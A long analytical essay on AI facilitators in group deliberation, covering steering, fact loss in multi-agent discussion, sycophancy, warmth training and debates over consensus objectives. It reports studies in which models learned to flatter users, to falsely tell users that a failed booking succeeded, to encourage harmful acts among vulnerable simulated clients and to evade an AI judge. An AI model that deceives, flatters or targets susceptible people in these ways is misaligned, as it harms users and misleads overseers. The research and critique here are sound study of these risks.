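A summary can also determine what people discuss next. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tests a method called Dynamic Deliberation on an online platform. Between rounds of discussion, an AI system writes a consensus statement and participants vote on it. The system then proposes a focus for the next round to refine and extend the emerging agreement. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

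These results are encouraging, but they don't show which part of the method was responsible. The comparison groups kept discussing the original question, so any sensible new question might have enriched the conversation. The larger effect on people with extreme views is also hard to interpret. These people may have heard reasons they had not considered, or the system may have moved the discussion away from their sharpest disagreements with everyone else.

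Participants in Dynamic Deliberation have some protection because they can vote to reject a statement. They will find it harder to notice what the proposed focus leaves out. Suppose the five neighbours approve "Our high street should be safe, lively and easy to reach", and the system proposes that they discuss crossings next. They may have a detailed and friendly conversation about crossings and never return to the question of whether to close the street to cars.

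### Facts that disappear from AI discussions

Repeated rounds of summary and response might also gradually remove the facts behind an agreement. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in discussions between AI agents, using a framework called DelibTrace. They broke the background to each issue into separate facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial answer of yes or no. The agents then discussed 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 issues from the news for three rounds.

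By the third round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from all the agents' messages, depending on the model, the subject and who could communicate with whom. In one arrangement, GPT-4.1 agents discussing the news lost 68%. When the agents wrote three rounds without seeing one another's messages, they lost only 19%, so most of the loss came from the interaction. The agents' answers also became more alike. The surviving facts tended to be the more general ones, and in more than half of the cases another model judged that they would give a misleading picture of the issue.

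Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement among them but hardly any more facts. A mixture of models from different companies kept 60% of critical facts, compared with 36% for a mixture of GPT models. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues chose moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The group's final verdict was wrong in 19% of them.

These figures do not transfer directly to people. DelibTrace counts a fact as lost when it is missing from the agents' latest messages, but someone who mentions the price of a mosquito net once may still remember it when she votes. People also care about some facts because of their own lives, whereas the experimenters gave the agents both their facts and their opinions. In most tests, all the agents were copies of one model, so they shared a default opinion in a way that three people chosen at random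 do not. In most cases, the group ended up with the answer that the model gave when asked directly.

Human groups have a related weakness, since they tend to spend their time discussing information that everyone already has. Checking for lost facts would therefore be worthwhile wherever an AI system repeatedly summarises people's views, as in Tessler and colleagues' proposal to combine statements from many tables in stages. In the GPT-4.1 discussions of the news, each round kept about two-thirds to three-quarters of the remaining critical facts, and even modest losses add up over several stages.

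### Steering or manipulation

The finding that people can prefer a facilitator that does not measurably increase their agreement is the most secure, because Parisi and colleagues planned both measurements in advance. The loss to the women's charity is probable, while the explanation that the facilitators turned outliers into anchors is plausible but untested. The studies of minority views and Dynamic Deliberation are only suggestive about steering, since neither measured whether the AI system's choices changed a group's decision. DelibTrace provides only a hypothesis about people.

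None of this evidence shows deliberate manipulation. Nobody set out to take money from the Global Fund for Women, so philosophers who require intent would call the shift unintended steering. On Klenk's account, manipulation is influence that disregards whether it reveals reasons, so the principles-based facilitator does not seem to have manipulated its groups either. It was instructed to ask for reasons and often planned to do so, yet the shift was largest in its groups. A facilitator can evidently be designed to draw out reasons and still change the result.

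The facilitators in the first experiment are a harder case, because their instructions told them to aim for consensus and did not mention reasons. After Bear and Badger had accepted zero for the orphans, the facilitator wrote, "Once Alligator confirms we will have a clear group consensus." This did no harm, since Alligator had suggested the split. But the facilitator named the only person who had not yet agreed, which would have put real pressure on someone who objected. On Klenk's account, this comes close to manipulation, because the facilitator invited agreement without giving a reason for the split.

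## How approval and warmth make influence hard to notice

Participants in the charity experiments liked having an AI facilitator, and companies train chatbots partly to please their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer gives a model a prompt, rates its replies, and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Each rating combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

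People tend to like replies that agree with them, and even a slight preference can change a model a great deal. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write an agreeable reply or a candid one, and people prefer the agreeable one in 55% of comparisons. In the standard mathematical treatment of this kind of training, the odds of an agreeable reply become

(0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

where β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 1, the model writes the agreeable reply 55% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, and if β is 0.05, 98%. Other signals, such as correctness, may pull the other way.

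The result is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two forms of it. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not their claim is right. A chatbot that calls someone brilliant and then corrects their sum praises them without agreeing. Agreement has been common. In one earlier study cited by *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), models dropped their first answer for the user's 58% of the time.

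### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the company made the changes at the same time, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

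OpenAI's checks also failed to catch the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Their ratings were a poor check because the company had just trained the model to earn them. A council would make the same mistake if it trained a facilitator on participants' satisfaction and then evaluated it with a satisfaction survey.

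### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on user feedback can produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The users gave bad ratings when told about errors and could not see what the tool had done. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York given the weather.

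In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated clients who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every client rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the clients susceptible, with background notes hinting that these clients were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to identify and encourage these clients while giving everyone else proper advice.

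Such a small minority is enough because the model can gain their approval without losing anyone else's. The other 98% still get the replies they liked before, so if approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 100%, overall approval rises by one percentage point. An operator who watched the average would see a slight improvement. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers used an AI judge to filter out bad conversations during training, the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

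No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers admit that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that companies' chatbots do it. In a deliberation, the susceptible person might be someone who hates conflict. A facilitator that learned from participants' ratings could press that person to give way while treating confident members fairly, and most of the group would honestly report that it had behaved well.

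### Why flattery seems unbiased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people hold short conversations with chatbots in the three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the person's view on gun control or to question it, or gave it no instructions, while a control group chatted about dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, a newer model and three other topics, including abortion and immigration.

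Flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing ones did the reverse. People preferred the flattering chatbots and thought them unbiased, but thought the disagreeing ones highly biased. Judging facilitators by how neutral they seem may therefore penalise one who raises the best objection to a popular proposal and reward one who helps the group admire it.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation. So a person who has learned to discount compliments may still not notice that one-sided facts are changing their mind. Removing the compliments would make the chatbot less pleasant but leave much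 of its influence in place.

Selected facts can mislead even a careful reasoner, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows with a puzzle. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule for sequences of numbers, which was that every number was even. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, and a chatbot then shows her 8, 10, 12. If she gave her guess and the true rule equal odds at first, and a sequence like this is ten times as likely under her guess as under the true rule, then after two such sequences her odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. Her reasoning would be sound if the examples were random, but the chatbot chose them to fit her guess.

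In the experiment, an ordinary GPT chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Of the participants who saw random sequences instead, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. A facilitator who repeats only the true facts that favour a group's first idea puts the group in the same position.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts about quarrels from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point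 scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

In these experiments, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which deliberation is supposed to supply. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, some people learned that the advice came from an AI system, while others believed that a person had written it. The AI label lowered people's trust but did not reduce the advice's effect on their judgment.

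The size of the effect is less certain, because the comparison was with a disapproving chatbot. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was at fault. The researchers had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. Facilitators risk the same misreading, since "thanks, Ana, half for flood relief" may sound like support for the proposal.

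Chatbots do not always push people further in the direction they already lean. The estimates in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggest that an ordinary chatbot pulled people's decisions back from the direction they leaned, whether up or down. The effect evidently depends on the task, the model and its instructions.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed flattery by checking other sources, rewording a question or pretending to be someone else. These methods all rely on comparison, which is harder for members of a deliberating group. They have one facilitator and one conversation, and they can't easily return as different people to see whether the facilitator would have encouraged the opposite conclusion.

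People may also not want to check whether a system is influencing them. In a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, most people who could choose a style of AI preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Questionnaires about deliberation often ask whether people felt heard. This is a good question, but a flattering system can score well on it.

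### What happens when developers train for warmth

A developer can make a model more sycophantic without rewarding approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions factual questions, including medical ones. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user mentioned being sad.

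The abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, but the averages are the better guide. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so training alone did not explain the difference. The warm models did about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become less capable overall.

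The likely explanation is that models learn from human writing, where people being kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the kind phrases may pick up the evasions too. The earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at combining warmth with reliability.

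These results seem to conflict with another finding by Cheng and colleagues. In an experiment with 804 people, they varied a reply's tone (friendly or machine-like) independently of whether it endorsed the person's behaviour. Endorsement changed people's judgments, but the friendly tone made no significant difference. The two studies are consistent if warmth does little harm when the content stays the same, but training for warmth tends to change the content. Suppose Ana says that the flood has broken her heart and that a mosquito net costs $50. A facilitator can comfort her and still correct the price, but a sponsor who asks for a warmer facilitator may get one that doesn't correct it.

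### Whether a group curbs flattery

When the approval comes from a group, the system has several people to please, and they may want different things. Take the five neighbours again, three of whom want to close the high street on Saturdays. Suppose a facilitator can make one of three remarks, and that the neighbours would rate them as follows, from 1 to 5:

| Remark | The three in favour | The two against | Average |
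|---|---|---|---|
| "Closing the street would be a bold and popular step" | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| "How would the shops get their Saturday deliveries?" | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| "Thank you all for such a thoughtful discussion" | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A facilitator that learns from average ratings will thank everyone, and one that learns from majority preferences will praise the closure. Neither will ask about deliveries, the only question that might help the neighbours decide.

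Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green are more hopeful about groups. They argue that a chatbot with a single user is under pressure to flatter, because that user may otherwise cancel the subscription. In a family chat about a holiday, they say, the same model has to reconcile several people's wishes, so the pressure to please leads it to help the family coordinate. They attribute the difference to the social setting and think the model itself need not change.

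Sycophantic agreement is harder to hide in a divided group. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* treats siding with both of two opposed users as a form of sycophancy, because a model can do so only by making inconsistent moral judgments. It can do this unnoticed in two private chats, but in a shared chat both users would see it tell each of them that they were right. A shared chat does much less about praise, since a facilitator can compliment both users without contradicting itself.

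The protection a group offers also depends on how it is set up. Some live facilitators send private messages to single members, which recreates the two separate chats. A group whose members already agree is little better protected than a single user, and may be worse off, because each member hears the others approve. The commercial pressure also remains in a group, though it may shift to the sponsor, who wants satisfied participants.

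The Habermas Machine offers some support, since its designers trained it to win groups' approval and it still did not simply side with the majority. But it relies on a simulated election, so although it shows that engineers can build such a system for a group, it is little evidence of what an ordinary chatbot would do when added to a group chat.

Research on ordinary models is less encouraging. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers usually train models on conversations with one user and reduce people's preferences to a single score. When several people share a chatbot, the software typically combines their messages into one user's turn. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks such as handling conflicting instructions and arranging a meeting. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed,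 and some finalised the meeting arrangements too soon.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that such models may favour whoever writes most assertively. Their tests had clear right answers, for example, that a chief executive outranks an engineer. Members of a citizens' assembly have equal standing, so a facilitator has no ranking to follow, and the results may not carry over.

A model might also please a group by following its majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had models answer questions after seeing the answers of seven AI peers. When all seven were against the right answer, the smallest models followed them about 28% of the time. This rate did not improve when one peer gave the right answer, and it fell to 3.5% only when four did. For people, a single ally is often enough to relieve the pressure to conform. Large models followed a unanimous group only 7% of the time, and less often with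 each added ally. The worry therefore applies mainly to small models, though the experiment used AI peers rather than people.

The charity experiments count against the strongest version of Tang and Green's claim. Their facilitators served three people in an open chat, yet probably still shifted where the money went. But steering is different from flattery, and none of these studies directly compares private chats with group chats. A proper test would give one model the same false claim in a private chat, in a divided group and in a group that believed it, and count how often the model agreed. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to think that open disagreement restrains one form of flattery and that the group setting alone guarantees little else.

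### Ranking and rewriting for tone

Some systems act on the tone of participants' messages. They may show positive messages first, hold back hostile ones, or suggest politer wording before someone posts. Enríquez and colleagues want deliberation platforms to flag potentially offensive language and offer other phrasings. They argue that software can do this for tens of thousands of people at once, a scale at which human moderators would cost too much. They add that moderation should not suppress substantive disagreement.

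That condition is hard to meet if the software scores tone alone. Suppose tenants are discussing repairs with their council, and one writes, "You knew about the mould in March. My son was in hospital in May. Who decided to wait?" Another writes, "Great to see everyone working together on housing!" The software gives the first message 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for positive tone, and the second 0.3 and 0.9. If tone has weight w and relevance has weight 1 − w, the first message scores 0.9 − 0.8w and the second scores 0.3 + 0.6w. The cheerful message scores higher when w exceeds about 0.43.

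Rewriting can do similar damage. "I have some concerns about the timing of the mould repairs" is polite, but it omits the hospital, the dates and the accusation that someone knew. Other residents would reasonably conclude that the problem was minor.

The objection is that such systems penalise justified anger, and therefore the people with the most to be angry about. Grillo made a similar complaint about mandatory mediation. Anger can indicate how serious a harm was and who may be responsible.

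Civility still matters because hostile messages drive away people who may have something to say. A tone tool can encourage civility without weakening a complaint if it treats insults differently from accusations. If the tenant had also called the housing officer a moron, the software could suggest deleting the insult and leave the dates, the hospital and the question unchanged.

The best-known experiment on rewording supports this gentler approach. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues reported pairing people who disagreed about gun regulation for online conversations. In some pairs, an AI system suggested rephrasings that one person could use or ignore. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing people's views on policy, which is good evidence that help with wording need not be covert persuasion.

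The experiment doesn't settle what would happen in a group that has to make a decision. The pairs discussed guns, on which many Americans have firm views, and they did not have to agree on anything. The council's tenants have to choose priorities, and a softened complaint about mould could lose its place on the list even if nobody changed their opinion about mould. The writers in the experiment also saw each suggestion and could refuse it, but someone whose message the software has moved to the bottom of the page may never find out.

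### Warmth that helps people speak

Warmth can also help people speak frankly, as the professionals in the study by Mansbridge and colleagues recognised, so these risks are not a reason for facilitators to be cold. Warmth becomes a problem when a kind remark makes the next objection harder to raise.

Suppose Ben says he doubts the flood money would save many lives. The facilitator could reply, "Thanks, Ben, I'm glad you raised that. What makes you doubt it?" This is warm towards Ben without taking a position on his claim, and it shows Chloe that disagreement is welcome. The facilitator could instead say, "Thanks, everyone. It's lovely how close we're getting." This is just as warm, but now Ben would spoil the mood by pressing his point, and Chloe has learned that the facilitator likes agreement.

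A facilitator's pattern of approval over a whole discussion matters more than any single remark. A facilitator who thanks people after eight in ten agreements but only two in ten objections teaches the group which contributions are welcome, even if every thank-you is polite and deserved. Participants would probably remember the facilitator as encouraging, and a sentiment score would count every thank-you as positive, so the imbalance could go unnoticed.

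## Whether a deliberative system should aim at agreement

A sponsor can retrain a facilitator who mainly thanks people for agreeing. Several critics of the Habermas Machine think the main fault is the goal of agreement itself, which such corrections leave in place. They argue that a designer who decides that a discussion should end in agreement has settled a political question before anyone speaks. If they are right, safeguards can only reduce the harm this causes.

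### The case against the goal

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design makes agreement necessary as well as desirable. A session cannot end with participants finding their positions irreconcilable, because the machine has failed if it produces no group statement. In his view, this breaks two conditions of democratic debate, reflexivity (citizens may challenge anything, including the procedure) and fallibility (every result stays open to challenge). He adds that participants never argue with one another, so when they change their minds, it is because of a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept.

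The last point goes too far, because group statements contain reasons, and a good reason can persuade someone even if a machine passes it on. The design always produces a winning statement but doesn't make everyone agree. More than 60% of the first set of groups were still not unanimous at the end.

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Sætra objects that people who only exchange texts with a machine are not deliberating. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, so a system that avoids them loses much of the benefit of deliberation. He points out that the 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or trust their opponents. He also fears that people will examine an AI system's statements less critically if they regard it as neutral, which would make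 it a "consensus machine". He accepts that technology might be able to optimise the search for consensus, as long as nobody mistakes that for deliberation.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more moderate. Volpe thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is and what kind of rationality it assumes. These questions bear on practical autonomy, roughly people's capacity to decide for themselves how to act. If the five neighbours approve a text that none of them would have written, they have agreed in the sense of signing it, but they may not have decided anything together.

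The most sweeping criticism is in Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), which argues that an AI system must optimise for something, and that choosing agreement as the objective settles in advance a question that democracy exists to keep open. She calls the problem "categorical", meaning that neither better objectives nor more careful training can solve it.

Wichers relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values cannot be reconciled. Justice conflicts with mercy, for example, and a court that lets a repentant thief off lightly cannot also give him the full sentence he deserves, however long the judges deliberate. On this view, democracy's merit is that people who lose keep their standing and can challenge the decision later through opposition parties, minority protections and courts. Nobody can appeal to an algorithm in this way.

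The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom both Palomo Hernández and Wichers cite, treats conflict as a permanent and essential part of politics. She thinks people should resist the drive towards consensus, because presenting a settlement as everyone's view hides the people it left out.

Neither Berlin nor Mouffe gives a reason to leave every dispute open. Berlin said that some conflicts have no solution, but he also thought politics should maintain an "uneasy equilibrium" between values, which requires a lot of compromise. The high street dispute might be a real conflict between quiet and trade, or it might disappear once the neighbours learn when the deliveries arrive. A system that only predicts approval can do so without establishing which is the case.

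### What Habermas meant by agreement

Palomo Hernández thinks the designers misunderstood Habermas. They named the machine after him on the grounds that ideal deliberation ends in agreement, but Palomo Hernández reports that Habermas (2022), in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, calls consensus "unattainable" and requires only that people be oriented towards agreement.

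When Ben tells Ana what a mosquito net costs, he offers the price as something she also has reason to consider. If he only wanted her to move her money and did not care whether she could accept his reason, he would be acting strategically. Arguing therefore requires openness to agreement, but that openness does not determine how the argument ends, and Ana may hear Ben out and still prefer flood relief.

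This reading treats disagreement as a legitimate result. Habermas presumes that a decision reached through open debate is rational, but later debate can overturn that presumption. Palomo Hernández follows the political theorist Patchen Markell, who argues that an orientation towards agreement even requires people to contest decisions. The reading also suits the societies Habermas was writing about, which tend to lack a widely shared religion or world view, according to *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*.

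The designers' reading is not clearly wrong, however. Someone can believe that ideal participants with unlimited time would agree, and still not expect five real people to agree in 15 minutes. Even if ideal discussions would produce agreement, it is a mistake to score real ones by it. People short of time may agree soonest by dropping the hardest part of the question. An orientation towards agreement does not justify the goal that Tessler and colleagues described in 2024 as "maximizing group approval ratings".

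### The defence of common ground

Groups often have to act on a single text. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues cite a party platform, the wording of a law and an international agreement. *Habermolt* likewise aims at a shared position that a group can act on. Even when a group votes, somebody has to write the text it votes on. But the 2024 paper's claim that agreement is "a prerequisite to act collectively" is too strong, because the neighbours could also act on a 3–2 vote.

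People also overestimate how far apart they are. Enríquez and colleagues report that partisans systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are. If two camps stand at 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, and each believes the other is 30 points further away than it is, both see a gap of 50 points instead of 20. In an experiment that Enríquez and colleagues cite, showing people how opinion was actually distributed increased consensus between partisans and their willingness to act together.

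This is a good argument for telling people what others think, but a weaker one for writing statements to win their approval. Enríquez and colleagues similarly favour AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already stated, and warn that AI that generates consensus statements may replace deliberation. Accurate information is not always enough to increase agreement, though. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants agreed more after reading group statements, but not after reading one another's opinions.

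Tessler and colleagues reply to their critics that participants remain in control because they can criticise, revise or reject the machine's proposals. They do not intend the system to make binding policies. In their surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is plausible because they wrote and voted in private. But the 2024 procedure ended with a choice between the original statement and the revised one, without the option of having no statement. Participants could rate both badly, but the organiser would decide whether that counted as a rejection.

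Failing to agree has drawbacks too. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other experts in the United States helped redesign the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Both doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years. Until a group settles on a change, the old rule usually stays in force. Open argument also favours some people over others. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls suit people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and so tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers.

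Aiming at agreement can preserve the status quo whether or not people reach agreement. If a council needs near-unanimity to change anything, anyone who likes things as they are can block a change by holding out. The cars also stay where they are if the neighbours agree only on "safe, lively and easy to reach".

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, offer a middle position. They accept and value disagreement over values, beliefs and preferences, but argue that people who disagree can still reach a meta-consensus, an agreement about the terms of their disagreement. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) summarises its three forms, which the neighbours might reach as follows:

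| Form | What people agree on | On the high street |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Which values are legitimate | Children's safety and the shops' income both matter |
| Epistemic | Which reasons and beliefs are credible | Most deliveries come before ten, and losing trade is a reasonable worry |
| Preference | Which options are open | Close all day, close from ten, or stay open |

The neighbours could accept all of this and still vote 3–2, but the two who lost would know that the others had understood their case.

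The machine's designers accept something similar. Their follow-up counts "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a form of common ground, and cites Mouffe on recognising legitimate differences. This brings them closer to their critics than the word "consensus" suggests. But Wichers complains that the 2024 paper acknowledged lasting disagreement while the machine was not designed for it. The follow-up does not fully resolve this complaint, because the machine still selects statements for endorsement.

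A facilitator can steer a meta-consensus as well, and Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that its content and the conditions that produce it need close attention. Few could object to the New Haven officials' list of options, but it left out the residents' main complaint.

In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) add another desirable outcome, which they call inter-subjective rationality. A group has it when its members agree on the reasons to the same extent that they agree on what to do. Researchers can estimate it by comparing participants in pairs, where r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the reasons and q is the correlation between their rankings of the options. A smaller average gap |r − q| across pairs indicates greater inter-subjective rationality.

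Two neighbours who rank the options identically for unrelated reasons might have q = 1 and r = 0.1, a gap of 0.9. Two neighbours who still disagree, and whose reasons explain the disagreement, might have q = −0.4 and r = −0.3, a gap of 0.1. This measure favours the second pair because their gap is smaller, although an agreement score would favour the first.

### Whether a better objective could help

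Wichers recommends AI that maps disagreement without choosing a side. She cites favourably Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot took more than 38,000 questions from voters. The chatbot helped the party notice that a significant minority doubted the other parties' promises to cut the consumption tax. Team Mirai took up their case and won 11 seats.

But software that maps disagreement also has an objective, such as dividing people into clusters that vote alike, so if every objective contains a political choice, mapping does too. Wichers notes that Polis makes divisive views less prominent and that Team Mirai's chatbot had a list of blocked terms. She calls Team Mirai's technology democratic because it did not try to produce agreement, but adds that the party still had to decide which concerns to represent, and that voters could respond to those choices in elections. A council could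 give people a similar chance to respond to a machine-written statement by putting it to an ordinary vote.

Changing the objective can also change what a system writes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes choosing the draft with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage is how well a draft reflects the main clusters of opinion, diversity is how well it reflects minority opinions, and erasure is how much important criticism it omits. Suppose a vague draft, "safe, lively and easy to reach", scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 on the four measures, and a draft that sets out the dispute about Saturdays scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If the weights add up to 1 and β, γ and δ are equal, the vague draft gets the higher total score only when α is above about 0.65.

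A fairer voting rule may not help with vagueness. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) suggests rules such as vote by veto, which let a group of voters strike out a share of the options roughly proportional to its size. This would protect the two neighbours who oppose the Saturday closure, because they could strike it out. But the other three could strike out keeping the street open every day, which would leave only the platitude.

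*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) suggests that a system should aim to base its revisions on reasons rather than aim for agreement. By that standard, a system should revise a draft because a neighbour has explained when the deliveries arrive, but not merely because she seems unhappy with it.

Better objectives can therefore help, but somebody still has to choose α, and the critics are right that this choice is political. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree beforehand on a range for each weight and sign it as a "deliberation constitution". They would need a way to agree on the constitution, but every institution faces this problem, including majority voting. Crooked Timber's *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (2013) takes persistent moral and material disagreement as the starting point of politics, and examines which institutions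 should structure it. A council that chose a system's objective in public and let people challenge it later would be doing ordinary politics.

Public consent does not always settle whether the system manipulates people. Suppose two firms hire a mediator to find any wording that both will sign. The firms know this is the aim, so the mediator does not wrong them by choosing words because both will accept them. Klenk might still call the influence manipulative because it is indifferent to reasons, but does not think such influence is always wrong.

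A citizens' assembly is different because it asks people outside it to respect its result on the grounds that members reached it by exchanging reasons. People outside the assembly did not consent to the objective, and the members' consent cannot make up for reasons missing from the discussion. The critics have shown that choosing agreement as the objective needs public consent, and their arguments suggest that an assembly needs more than consent. They have not shown that optimising for agreement is always manipulative.

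### What evidence would move each side

Part of the dispute is factual. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's results are "underdetermined" because they fit two explanations. Participants may have engaged with opposing opinions and reasoned their way to common ground, or the system may have found a framing that everyone could accept.

Researchers could test whether participants understand the opposing view by asking them, after a session, to give the best argument against their own position, and asking their opponents whether they put it fairly. A month later, researchers could test whether the agreement was real by asking each person what they think the group statement commits them to. If everyone who approved a statement about the high street expects the street to close at the same hour, they probably agreed on the plan itself. If three expect a closure and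 two expect none, they agreed only on the wording.

Good results would weaken Palomo Hernández's claim that an algorithm's predictions, rather than reasons, explain why people changed their minds. If participants also came to trust and respect their opponents more, Sætra's objection would be much weaker. If the results were poor, the machine's defenders could no longer cite high endorsement as evidence of good deliberation.

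The defenders' practical claims can also be tested. Researchers could randomly assign some groups to a system that seeks a joint statement, and others to one that sets out the disagreement and then holds a vote. If the voting groups decided as quickly as the others, and their losing members accepted the result as readily, there would be less reason to aim at agreement. If the voting groups stalled, or their most confident members got their way more often, the case for seeking common ground would be stronger.

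None of these results would refute Berlin or Mouffe, whose claims concern the nature of values and politics. But researchers could test whether participants share the designers' goal. Before a session, they could explain what the system will maximise, offer a version that maps disagreement instead, and count how many people choose each.

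## Design safeguards against steering

Designers have proposed several safeguards for different stages of a deliberation. One is to disclose what the system will maximise, so that people can at least treat its suggestions with more care. Experimenters have tested a few of the others, such as letting people criticise a draft, offering optional help with wording, asking questions instead of proposing answers, and replacing the single group statement with several. Most of the remaining ideas are plausible, but the people who proposed them have not tested them.

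### Before the discussion

The officials in New Haven got the show of hands they wanted by choosing what to ask, so one safeguard is to let participants help choose the questions. Before a council asks whether to close the high street on Saturdays, it could ask residents what they want to discuss and let them add other topics, such as bus fares, to the agenda. People who are used to consultations will be best at shaping the agenda. Civic AI, the website where Tang and Green set out their ideas, recommends paying participants and funding childcare and translation so that experienced organisations do not dominate. It also warns that early contributors can set the terms of a debate, and suggests giving extra prominence to late but important views, although somebody has to decide which views those are.

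These suggestions belong to the 6-Pack of Care, six principles that Tang and Green base on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. Each amounts to a question about an AI system:

- Attentiveness: what do the people closest to the problem see that institutions miss?
- Responsibility: who is accountable if the system fails?
- Competence: does it work in practice?
- Responsiveness: can people contest a result and force a repair?
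- Solidarity: do the surrounding institutions reward cooperation and let people leave?
- Symbiosis: does the system stay local, and stop when people no longer need it?

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls the framework an invitation and says it is unfinished.

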